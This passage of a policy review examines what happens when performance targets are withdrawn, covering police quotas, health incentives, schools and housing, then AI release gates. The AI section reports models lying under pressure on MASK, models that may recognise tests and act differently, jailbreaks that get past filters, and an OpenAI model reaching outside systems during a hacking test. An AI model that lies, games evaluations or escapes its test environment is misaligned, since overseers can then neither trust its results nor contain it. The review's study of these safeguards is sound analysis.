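|---|---|---|
| Share of stops that end in a ticket | about 44% | up 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Tickets per county per month | not given | up 54 to 391 |
| Share of stops that turn up contraband (Illinois and Rhode Island only) | 0.57% | up 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |

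There is no sign that the bans reduced ticketing, as they should have if quotas had been making officers write unnecessary tickets. More encouragingly, contraband finds rose from about six per thousand stops to between nine and eleven, which could mean that officers were choosing whom to stop and search more carefully. But that result is based on only two states.

The evidence that the bans increased ticketing is weaker than it looks. The estimates for tickets per county differ sevenfold depending on the method. Ticketing rates also fell gradually in the comparison states after the bans, so part of the estimated increase depends on assuming that rates in the four states with bans would otherwise have fallen too. And although the data cover many counties, each ban applied to a whole state, so there are only four changes in the law to study. It is safer to conclude that the bans didn't noticeably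 reduce ticketing than that they increased it.

The stop records also don't show whether a patrol had a quota before the ban, or whether its supervisors dropped it afterwards. Edwards and Rushin think many patrols may not have changed much. Rhode Island and Tennessee forbid managers to judge officers solely on tickets or stops, but allow them to count these among other factors. Some departments circulate each officer's figures among colleagues, and the competition may push officers as hard as a quota did. Enforcement of the bans is rare, and usually depends on officers or their union going to court.

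A department can use a points system instead of a ticket quota. The city of Sparta, Illinois, required day-shift officers to earn 82 points a month, with two points for a ticket, one for a warning, and others for things like court appearances and overtime. An officer could reach 82 with 41 tickets, or without writing any. The police union sued, and in 2020 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled the system unlawful because it awarded points for tickets. Illinois departments may still count stops, arrests and written warnings.

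New York City's police department evaded a quota ban in the same way, on a larger scale. In 2010 a newspaper published secret recordings of the department's supervisors threatening officers who wrote too few tickets or stopped too few people. That summer the state extended its quota ban to arrests and stops. A police chief then told supervisors that the law prohibited only specific numerical objectives and penalties for missing them, and the department kept assessing officers by their activity. A federal judge, Shira Scheindlin, later found it hard to see how the department's "performance goals" differed from quotas.

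Pedestrian stops in New York stayed fairly steady for more than a year after the quota ban. They began to fall sharply in around 2012, when thousands of people marched against the stops, and kept falling up to August 2013, when Scheindlin ruled against the city. This timing suggests that the protests and the lawsuit caused the drop rather than the ban, but timing is the only evidence, because Edwards and Rushin had no similar city to compare with New York.

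There appears to be no comparable evaluation of bans on arrest quotas. Edwards and Rushin did not measure crime or road accidents, so their study does not show whether dropping quotas affected public safety.

### The end of Dutch fine quotas

The Netherlands abolished its quotas more than once. The national government removed them from its contracts with police forces in 2007, but according to a parliamentary motion by Van Raak and Griffith (2009), eight in ten patrol officers said their superiors still judged them by the number of tickets they wrote. DutchNews' *Quotas for police fines are widespread* (2010) cites a newspaper report that police in Rotterdam faced a pay cut if they handed out fewer than 120 fines a year.

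A new Dutch government announced the end of police quotas in November 2010. In January 2011 the security and justice minister, Ivo Opstelten, had to write to parliament to confirm that they were over (Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie, 2011). He admitted that some forces did not seem to have complied, and borrowed a British slogan, "chasing criminals, not chasing targets".

The number of fines issued by Dutch police fell at once. DutchNews' *Police hand out fewer on the spot fines as quota is abolished* (2011) reports 7.3 million fines in the first nine months of 2011, down from 8.5 million a year earlier, and says the end of quotas was probably the reason. The full-year figures weaken that explanation. According to DutchNews' *Fewer fines for speeding* (2012), fines fell by 1.2 million to 9.7 million, and speeding tickets accounted for 900,000 of the fall. Prosecutors attributed the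 drop in speeding tickets to road works, which had put speed-control systems out of action more often. Only about 300,000 of the fall, or a quarter, came from other offences, such as cycling without working lights or driving without a seat belt. Officers have to notice these offences and decide to act on them, so quotas are more likely to have affected these fines.

The official evaluation, by the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, examined why police traffic stops fell between 2007 and 2010. According to a summary that ministers gave the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in its 2014–15 session, the centre attributed 78% of the fall to lighter traffic during the economic crisis, 13% to changes in the behaviour of police or the public, and 9% to the end of quotas. The 9% can't be the full effect of ending quotas, because the study period ended only weeks after the November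 2010 announcement.

Police stops kept falling after 2010, and ministers conceded that nobody had systematically studied why. SWOV's *ETSC*, a news item from the Dutch road safety institute, reports that the number in 2015 was 17% of the 2007 figure. Fines from cameras, which never had a quota, stayed stable over ten years, according to SWOV's *Traffic enforcement*. This contrast could mean that officers wrote fewer tickets once nobody required them to, but it fits equally well with police forces having other priorities, and SWOV complains that traffic enforcement isn't a national priority. Dutch road deaths rose by 9% in 2015, to 621, but a single year's rise can't show that dropping quotas caused deaths.

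### National police targets return

In England and Wales, pressure to bring back numbers was building by the end of 2019. Gibbs quotes officers who said detections had again become a key performance indicator, and a chief constable who warned the government was "going down the road of targets". Ministers were worried about falling arrests and prosecutions. Gibbs opposed a return to the old regime but accepted that the police had found no other way to prove they were effective.

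National targets formally returned with the Home Office's framework of January 2026. Forces must answer 90% of emergency calls within ten seconds, and reach 90% of the most urgent incidents within 15 minutes in towns or 20 in the countryside. Curtis had warned chief constables that numerical targets for call handling and response times could do harm. For most other measures, including recorded crime, the framework sets no numerical target and at most a desired direction. It also lists indicators to monitor, partly to detect perverse effects.

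Those extra indicators may not catch all of them. Suppose a force answers 90 of every 100 emergency calls in five seconds and leaves the other ten callers waiting for two minutes. It meets the target, and the median wait, which the Home Office also monitors, is five seconds, so neither measure shows the ten long waits. Response times have a different weakness. The police decide which incidents count as most urgent, and pressure to respond quickly could distort that choice, as it did for English ambulance services.

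It will also be hard to tell whether police respond faster under the new target than they did in the years without one. Forces report response times voluntarily while officials develop a common data standard, so there is no reliable national baseline. This also makes it difficult to establish what happened to response times after May scrapped the Policing Pledge.

The consequence of poor performance is a lower grade. Police Professional's *Every force assigned a performance level under new HMICFRS system* (2026) reports the first results, from July, when the chief inspector of constabulary put 29 forces at Level One, where no intervention is needed, and 13 at Level Two. A force at Level Four, or special measures, would have a legal duty to act on the inspectorate's recommendations, according to the College of Policing's *About the policing performance system*. No force is at that level yet.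 The chief inspector considers inspections and local circumstances as well as the figures, so missing a 90% threshold doesn't automatically lower a force's grade. Lincolnshire is the only force at Level Three, partly because it needs to reach callers within the attendance times it set and published itself.

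## What separates the cases where performance fell from those where it held?

English family doctors went on measuring blood pressure after one payment for it ended in 2011, but recorded far less lifestyle advice after payment for that ended in 2014. Welsh exam results fell behind England's after Wales abolished league tables, while the number of English children entering the justice system kept falling after ministers dropped the police target. Five things could explain such differences. Officials may have withdrawn only indicators on which performance was already secure. Another incentive may still have covered the work. Measurement and publication may have continued. Staff may have been able to do the work as part of other tasks. Money or demand may have changed at the same time. Several of these usually apply at once, so cases where one organisation had two different results are especially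 useful.

### Two results in one health system

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces, is such an organisation. In *Sustainability of Quality Improvement Following Removal of Pay-for-Performance Incentives*, Benzer, Young and colleagues (2014) followed 128 of its hospitals from 2004 to 2010. Managers earned bonuses if their hospital reached a set percentage on measures such as prompt antibiotics for pneumonia, and could share the money with clinical staff. Between 2007 and 2009 the administration removed seven measures from the bonus scheme.

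Performance held after the bonuses ended. The share of pneumonia patients who received antibiotics in time had risen from 64% to 82% under the bonus, and it was 85% at the end of the study. Six of the seven measures showed no significant trend in the year after their bonus ended, and the seventh rose before falling back. Independent reviewers compiled the figures from patients' records, so hospitals could not easily inflate them.

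However, all seven scores were 1 to 4 percentage points lower in the first quarter without the bonus than in the last quarter with it, and five finished 2 to 4 points below that last quarter. These losses were small compared with the earlier gains of up to 22 points. *Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care* (El-Shal, Cubi-Molla and Jofre-Bonet, 2022) also describes a study by Hysong and colleagues of 17 measures of the administration's outpatient care at 133 medical centres. None of the measures deteriorated after officials stopped actively monitoring them.

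A randomised trial in the same system, *Effects of Individual Physician-Level and Practice-Level Financial Incentives on Hypertension Care* (Petersen, Simpson and colleagues, 2013), found the opposite. It assigned 12 clinics to pay individual doctors, whole teams, both or nobody for good blood pressure care. Doctors in the individual group earned an average of $2,672 in bonuses over the trial, about 1.6% of a year's salary. The share of their patients with controlled blood pressure, or an appropriate response to a high reading, rose from 75% to 84%. In the group without bonuses, it stayed at 86%.

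The researchers then stopped both the payments and the feedback reports, waited a year and measured again. The median doctor in the individual group had fallen by 2.5 points, and the median unpaid doctor had not changed. After adjustment for each doctor's final score under the scheme, the three paid groups were 7 to 9 points behind the unpaid one. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 12 clinics and about a third of the doctors had left. Because scores did not fall back to their starting level, the review *The Theory of Value-Based Payment Incentives and Their Application to Health Care* does not treat the trial as evidence that payment had displaced doctors' motivation.

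The clinics lost their feedback along with the money, whereas the hospitals kept their feedback. The hospital bonuses also went to managers, who could reorganise a ward, while much of the clinic money went to doctors, who had to act patient by patient. Benzer and colleagues suggest that this second difference matters, but performance also fell in the clinics that paid whole teams.

### Indicators that were already secure

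Six of the seven hospital measures were above 90% when their bonuses ended, and the indicators that England withdrew in 2011 had similar scores. If a high score were enough to sustain performance, indicators that started high should lose less than those that started low.

Ho and colleagues tested whether an indicator's score before withdrawal was related to its later change, using the 31 withdrawn British indicators in their review. The correlation was 0.16 after one year and 0.13 after three, and either could be due to chance. Even at 0.16, the starting score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the losses. When payments began, the correlation between starting score and change was −0.77, because practices improved most where they had been doing worst.

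The review leaves out the eight English indicators that stayed level, which would have strengthened the case for this explanation. But the other evidence weakens it. The antibiotic measure held at only 82%, while the share of patients starting planned hospital care within 18 weeks was above its threshold in June 2010 and still fell. A score can be high because the work has become routine or because someone is still paying for it, and officials can't tell which from the score alone.

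### Work that another incentive still covered

Seven of the eight English indicators that stayed level still helped practices earn another payment. Egypt is a similar case in a poorer country. From 2001 the government paid some public clinics according to 11 indicators, including antenatal visits and contraceptive use. Clinics received the full bonus if they met more than 75% of their targets and nothing if they met less than 61%. Bonuses could reach 275% of a worker's basic salary. The funds that paid the bonuses ran short of money, and the scheme ended everywhere in September 2008.

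El-Shal and colleagues matched women in six national household surveys to their nearest clinic and compared areas whose clinics had lost the bonus with areas whose clinics had never had it. The women reported their own care, so changes in clinics' record-keeping could not affect the results. The bonus had directly rewarded modern contraceptive use and making at least four antenatal visits, and neither fell significantly relative to the comparison areas.

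Performance fell on work that the scheme had encouraged only indirectly. The share of contraceptive users who had heard about alternative methods was 11.3 percentage points lower than the comparison implied, and the share of pregnant women who received iron supplements was 9.4 points lower. El-Shal and colleagues think that the bonus had created lasting habits in the work it paid for. But the government replaced the bonus with payments linked to the number of outpatient visits, so clinics still had a financial reason to bring women in and much less reason to do more once they arrived. The bonus seems to have encouraged unpaid work along with the work it paid for, whereas the theory of competing tasks would predict that neglected work recovers after a bonus ends.

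The study also estimates that the death rate among children under five rose by 2.7 percentage points. That is hard to accept at face value, because only 2.3% of children in the comparison areas died in 2014, and the margin of error runs from almost zero to about five points. The only survey after the change took place six years later, and there had been a revolution in between.

Other cover does not explain everything, since asthma vaccinations in England held up largely without it.

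### Measurement and publication

The veterans' hospitals still received their scores every quarter for at least a year after the bonuses ended, and annual reports made the scores public. Benzer and colleagues accept that reporting alone might have produced much the same pattern. The obvious objection is Scotland, where family doctors' recorded care fell even though data collection continued.

Publishing performance figures seems to help when readers can act on them in ways the provider fears, as with the Welsh league tables. Figures that carry no consequences may go unread. In the blood pressure trial, doctors in every group could look up reports on their own performance, and 67% of participants in the paid groups did so, compared with 25% in the unpaid group.

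The known cases lean towards places where someone kept counting, and they may understate the harm done where nobody did.

### Work that continues by default

In the review by Ho and colleagues, performance fell far more on tasks that needed a separate effort, such as a diabetic foot check, than on tasks that staff could do in passing. Studies outside Britain show a similar difference. In the review by El-Shal and colleagues, screening for diabetic eye disease and cervical cancer, which usually requires its own appointment, fell in the United States when incentives ended. American radiologists who had learned to finish their reports faster for a bonus stayed fast after the bonus ended.

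Still, even the easy British tasks lost a median of 18 points over three years, while treatments lost less than 3. A patient on a repeat prescription keeps getting the drug unless somebody stops it, but a nurse has to take and record each blood pressure reading. Whether the work continues by default may therefore matter more than whether it is easy, which would also fit the asthma vaccinations. In the interview *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?* (2018), Bruce Guthrie, who helped investigate England's 2014 withdrawal, similarly says that losses were around 10% for care that practices already delivered systematically and much larger for other care, such as lifestyle advice. Some of that gap reflects what staff stopped writing down.

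Routines can also fade after a delay. *Long-Term Effects of Financial Incentives for General Practitioners on Quality Indicators* reports a randomised trial of payments to family doctors for diabetes care. The share of patients with blood pressure on target kept rising for six months after the payments stopped, to about 5% above its starting level, then fell by about 3% over the next six months. With only six months of follow-up, the gain would have looked permanent. The Argentine clinics, which kept their higher rate of early prenatal visits for at least two years, are better evidence that a routine can last.

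### Changes in money and demand

Growing demand lengthens hospital waits, which rose in England even under formal targets. Performance can also fall without a loss of income, as it did among English family doctors after 2014.

An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo provides the best test of whether performance falls because of lost income or lost motivation. *Misplaced Effort* (Huillery and Seban, 2016) describes the experiment, which covered 96 health areas. In half of them, each facility received the conventional fixed sum based on its staff. In the other half, facilities were paid according to how many patients they treated for particular services. The total budget was the same for both groups, and the payments ended for both in 2012.

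The performance payments failed even while they were in place. Staff came to work more often, ran more outreach sessions and cut their fees, but fewer patients came, and the facilities' revenue was 42% lower than in the fixed-pay group. *What Happens When Donors Pull Out?* (Maini, Lohmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that after the payments ended, attendance dropped in both groups, but by more among staff who had been on performance pay. These staff were also less motivated than the fixed-pay group and attached more importance to money, and their lower income did not explain these differences.

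This is the strongest evidence in the record that a performance payment can leave staff less motivated than an unconditional payment would. But these staff had also worked harder for a third less income, which could itself have lowered their motivation. The 2016 draft concluded that displaced motivation did not seem to explain the poor results, while the published version, *Financial Incentives, Efforts, and Performances in the Health Sector* (Huillery and Seban, 2021), reports that intrinsic motivation decreased.

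Maini and colleagues surveyed health workers elsewhere in the country, where British aid had paid some of them $75 a month, plus $25 if their facility scored well enough. Both payments had been phased out by March 2014. Within about two months, the survey covered 118 workers who had lost the payments and 335 who had never had them. On a five-point scale, the former recipients scored 0.43 lower on pride in their work and 0.20 lower on conscientiousness, after adjustment for differences in staff and facilities. In interviews, nurses said they now made less effort.

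This can't be attributed to performance pay alone. Three-quarters of the lost money was a fixed supplement, and patients' fees rose as it ended. The largest gap between the groups, 0.62, was in satisfaction with equipment and supplies, which the scheme had never provided. About 72% of the former recipients' facilities were in one province, Maniema, compared with 5% of the others, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The survey mainly shows that poorly paid staff react badly to losing a large part of their income.

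### The main cases compared

| Case | What was withdrawn | What remained | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English planned care, 2010 | Central enforcement of the 18-week limit | Legal right, contracts, monthly figures | Down about 1.6 points, then recovered | Moderate: good timing, no comparison area |
| 14 English emergency departments, 2019–23 | Four-hour target and reporting | Other waiting measures | About 5 points further behind other trusts | Moderate: comparison group, but pandemic and mergers |
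| New Zealand emergency departments, from 2017 | Publication, later the threshold | Internal monitoring | Down 4.4 points before the pandemic | Weak: hospitals under wider strain |
| English family doctors, 2006 and 2011 | Payment for eight indicators | Related payments for seven | Level | Fairly strong on records |
| English family doctors, 2014 | Payment for 12 indicators | Much of the income | All 12 down, by 6 to 62 points in a year | Strong on records, weaker on care |
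| Scottish family doctors, 2016 | All indicator payments | Some data collection | 10 of 16 indicators lower after three years | Strong on records: England as comparison |
| Welsh schools, 2001 | League tables | Exams, inspections, funding by pupil numbers | 2.4 to 3.4 points lower on five good passes | Fairly strong: matched schools, external exams |
| English police and children, 2008–10 | Target for offences brought to justice | Schemes to divert children | Far fewer children with a criminal record | Moderate: a rival target also pushed this way |
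| US veterans' hospitals, 2007–09 | Managers' bonuses | Measurement and publication | Held, with small losses | Moderate: independent data, no comparison group |
| US veterans' clinics, 2010 | Payments and feedback | General quality monitoring | Part of the gain lost | Moderate: randomised, but 12 clinics |
| Egyptian clinics, 2008 | Bonuses on 11 indicators | Payment linked to visits | Rewarded work held, some related care worsened | Moderate: household surveys, one later survey |
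| Congolese experiment, 2012 | Performance pay and fixed pay | Patients' fees | Motivation lower after performance pay | Fairly strong on motivation |
| Argentine clinics | Temporary higher fee | Ordinary fee | Gain lasted at least two years | Strong: randomised |

The difference between these cases is best explained by whether another consequence was still attached to the work and whether the work continued by default. A high starting score alone predicts little. Publishing performance data matters where it can hurt the provider, and demand matters most in hospitals.

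That ranking is tentative because five yes-or-no explanations can combine in 32 ways, and there are only 13 cases, several of them from the same British payment scheme. Most of the results also measure recorded quality. The main exceptions are the Welsh exams, the reviews of veterans' records and the Egyptian household surveys.

There also appears to be no trial that randomly assigned providers to keep or lose a target. The American, Argentine and Congolese trials randomised who received a payment, then stopped it for every recipient. They can show whether former recipients differ from people who never had the incentive, but not how those recipients would have performed if it had continued. Guthrie has proposed randomising withdrawal at the end of large payment schemes.

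### England's housing targets

Housing offers a way to test these explanations outside health, schools and policing. Since 2018 a national formula has given each English council a number of homes to plan for every year. A council that couldn't show enough land for five years of building found it harder to refuse developers. In December 2023 the government made the formula's number advisory and stopped requiring councils with recent plans to show that supply of land each year. It kept publishing housing figures and testing councils on how many homes developers had built. A new government made the numbers mandatory again in December 2024.

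For housing targets, the explanations mostly predict a fall in performance. Housebuilding was well short of the national ambition of 300,000 homes a year, so the target was far from securely met, and the strongest remaining consequence of missing it was weaker than before. Drawing up a local plan takes years and arouses local opposition, so councils do not keep doing it by default.

England added about 221,000 homes in 2023–24 and about 209,000 in 2024–25. This fall matches the prediction, but builders had started many of those homes before the rules changed. The Bank of England had raised its interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25% between December 2021 and August 2023, which made mortgages more expensive and new homes harder to sell. The number of homes receiving planning permission was already falling before December 2023. Higher interest rates could therefore account for the whole decline in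 building.

Councils' plans are better evidence, because a council can write one whatever mortgages cost. Ministers announced the change in December 2022, a year before it took effect, and dozens of councils then paused or delayed their plans, as we would expect if the explanation based on default is right. A study that dated the withdrawal to December 2023 would therefore miss part of the effect. The return of mandatory numbers will be no easier to evaluate, because interest rates had begun to fall by then and the new government raised the national total to about 370,000 homes a year. Comparing councils just inside and just outside the exemption for recent plans would be more informative, because builders in both groups faced the same interest rates.

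## How are test scores used to decide whether an AI model may be released?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence set their own thresholds and have already withdrawn some of them. They test each model, the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant, before releasing it. Any condition the model must meet before release is called a release gate. A release gate is meant to prevent harm, whereas a hospital misses a waiting-time target only after its patients have waited too long.

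Most of these release rules began as voluntary promises. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023. Sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four joined later, but only twelve had published a policy by December 2025. The company usually writes the rule, runs the tests and marks the results.

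### What a company tests

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, gives a fairly typical account in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). A model card is a developer's public report on a model.

Some tests measure how much a model could help someone with bad intentions, so a high score is a warning. xAI switched off Grok 4's safeguards before running these tests. The model correctly answered 60% of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22% for human experts. It also solved 43% of a set of hacking challenges, but outside testers judged it weaker than a professional at carrying out a whole attack. xAI therefore added filters that block detailed questions about biological and chemical weapons, and relied on the model's general training to refuse hacking requests.

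Other tests check a model's safeguards. xAI sent Grok 4 thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, in six languages, and had another model judge whether it refused. xAI then repeated the requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions. Grok 4 answered 1% or fewer of the requests in every version of the test. xAI's later *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported that, because of an error, these results covered only the English requests.

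A third group of tests looks for bad tendencies, such as lying or agreeing with whatever the user believes. These tests are hard to run well because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In audits for xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model's output mentioned 9% of the time that it might be in a test, and xAI noted that the model could also have recognised a test without mentioning it.

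A bad result doesn't have to stop a release. The company can retrain the model, add a filter or offer the full version only to trusted customers, and then test again. The public may have to wait for the results. Nolan (2025) reported on 17 July, in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, that Grok 4 was already out, and its model card is dated 20 August.

### Capability thresholds and benchmark thresholds

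A capability threshold describes a dangerous level of ability, and a company whose model reaches it must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it removes the obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. No single score is enough to show that a model can do this, so OpenAI has to weigh different kinds of evidence. It can also act before it has that evidence. In December 2025 it was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, according to a Bloomberg item, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*.

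A benchmark threshold is a score that a model must reach on a fixed set of questions or tasks. It works like a public sector target, and if the model misses it, the company doesn't release the model. It is easier to check than a capability threshold, but its value depends on the quality of the test.

### xAI's two numbers

The plainest examples of benchmark thresholds come from xAI, which set two "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" in the December 2025 version of its safety framework (xAI, 2025). The first required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries from a set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The second was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

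MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will say what it believes when it is under pressure to lie. The tester asks about a fact in a situation where lying would help the model, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting, and compares the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. A model that lied on 499 of the 1,000 questions would pass. Unstable beliefs would also make it easier to pass, because an answer can't count as a lie if the model has no consistent belief on that question.

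The published results for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue.

| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Test | Under 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 2025 | 47% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 2025 | 63% | MASK | No |
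| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | Regraded MASK | No limit by then |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | Regraded MASK | No limit by then |

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score far over the limit. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), it compared the result with Grok 4's but did not mention the limit. It suggested that the cause might be safety training that taught the model to answer anything without clear criminal intent, and it was not seriously concerned because it expected people to use the model for coding rather than as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the rule made no exception for a model's intended use. This is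 a fair point. The December 2025 framework did allow that the benefits of a release might outweigh a risk shown by a benchmark, but xAI didn't make that argument on the card.

A pass didn't mean much either. Grok 4.1 was dishonest 3 to 6 percentage points more often than Grok 4 and still passed. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it isn't clearly below 50%. Four of the passing scores lie between 43% and 49%, which looks a little like the ambulance response times that clustered just under eight minutes. But four scores from closely related models are too few to show that xAI was aiming at the limit.

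*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, in a copy on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that xAI never specified whether its 1-in-20 limit applied to jailbreaks. This decides the result for Grok 4.1. Its filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions when users asked them directly, and 20% when they added text designed to manipulate it. Out of 200 such questions, the filter would let through 6 in the first case and 40 in the second, while the limit would allow at most 9. The model might still have refused some of those 40, so the true answer rate could be lower.

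### The numbers disappear

xAI removed both numbers from the version of the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 and did not explain why. In December it had planned to add more thresholds. xAI (2026) still requires testing before public release and promises to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable". But the decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including tests by human experts and how reliable the methods were.

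There are good reasons to prefer judgement to a single score, and if the LessWrong critic is right that the thresholds were "near-meaningless", removing them did little harm. But they did let outsiders compare a score with a published limit and see that 71.9% was above 50%. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry is below the thresholds in the company's framework. The framework has no published figures, so nobody outside the company can check that conclusion. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, higher than Grok 4.

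The first release after the change was Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the model's MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The company abolished the target in the same sense that hospital targets were abolished, although it kept measuring and publishing the results.

SpaceXAI also changed its grading so that an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That may well be sensible, since an actor reading a part isn't lying. But because of the change, the fall from 27% to 0.67% is very weak evidence that the models became more honest.

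With all its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of chemistry ones, and Grok 4.6 refused all of them. Both models would have met the old limit of answering 1 in 20 such requests if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

The three largest Western developers rely on capability thresholds rather than published pass marks. They differ even on whether a given danger needs a threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out the companies' rules on cyberattacks as of July 2026:

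| Company and framework | Cyberattack threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | Tests continue, but no result obliges the company to add safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One level | How much extra severe harm the model would enable, compared with a world without generative AI |

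The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Suppose a model can break into a company's network unaided, but criminals already have cheap tools that do the same. The model has the ability OpenAI describes, but it might add little to the harm Google DeepMind measures.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and no outside body can veto it.

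It is less clear who decides elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. Most companies left it unclear who had the final decision or a right of veto. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind described one. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest.

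The wording also leaves room for exceptions. Stelling and colleagues found that companies qualify serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Some companies also judge their own risk relative to their competitors'. OpenAI considers how much risk a model adds to what others have already released, and Google DeepMind says that its framework will protect society only if other developers do as much. This is reasonable for a single company, but if one developer relaxes a safeguard because a rival has, and the rival then does the same, standards fall even though no one set out to lower them.

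### Commitments that companies loosened

Anthropic made the most disputed change. It had committed to pause if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped those commitments in February 2026 when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version also left out cyberattacks as a category. In the previous version, Anthropic had described the danger but admitted that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were unclear, and it removed the category without settling either.

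Anthropic, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, calls safety "a collective action problem" because the total risk depends on what several developers do. On this view, a company that pauses alone gives up its lead to less careful rivals and makes nobody safer. Anterola and colleagues see the same problem but want a common minimum standard that outsiders can audit, because when one company adopts rules that are weaker or harder to verify, others come under pressure to match them.

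Other critics were blunter. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Twelve days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. So Anthropic can still pause without having committed to it, but it chose the length of this delay itself, and outsiders have no rule for judging whether six weeks was enough.

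eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model reached systems outside the company during an internal test of its hacking ability. In August, after this incident, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that kind, conceded that its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

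A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues write that developers can argue that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing, that controls would prevent harm even if it could, or that it is unlikely to try. Test scores affect which of these arguments a developer can make, rather than serving as a pass mark. Because Grok 4 did much better than human experts on virology questions, a developer couldn't argue that it was unable to help with virology. The developer would have to show that its filters worked, including against jailbreaks, and account for the 20% of manipulated questions that got past Grok 4.1's filter.

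A safety case can therefore use evidence that a single score leaves out. But someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough, and at OpenAI the company's own reviewers do. Stelling and colleagues found that such discretion makes it hard for outsiders to predict a decision, or to tell afterwards whether the company kept its word. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions of their frameworks without a clear justification. Without a list of changes, a reader can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat.

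### What the law makes binding

Neither European nor American law sets a score that a model must reach before release. The laws mostly require companies to write safety frameworks, and in some cases to follow them.

The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the Code's requirements for managing risk. xAI's June framework borrows its vocabulary from the Code, along with a formal step for deciding whether each risk is acceptable, but xAI applies its own criteria at that step.

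California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law therefore makes a company's voluntary release rules partly binding, but only as the company has written them, which gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. xAI described its December 2025 framework as complying with the law. Releasing a model with a score like Grok Code Fast 1's would have looked very much like a violation of that version. Since June 2026, the framework has had no numerical limit.

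New York's RAISE Act is similar. Anterola and colleagues say both state laws require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet Californian and European rules. It covers models that the company has deployed externally and some internal uses where a model might get round human oversight. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Keeping the two documents separate may put OpenAI's stricter internal practices out of reach of a fine.

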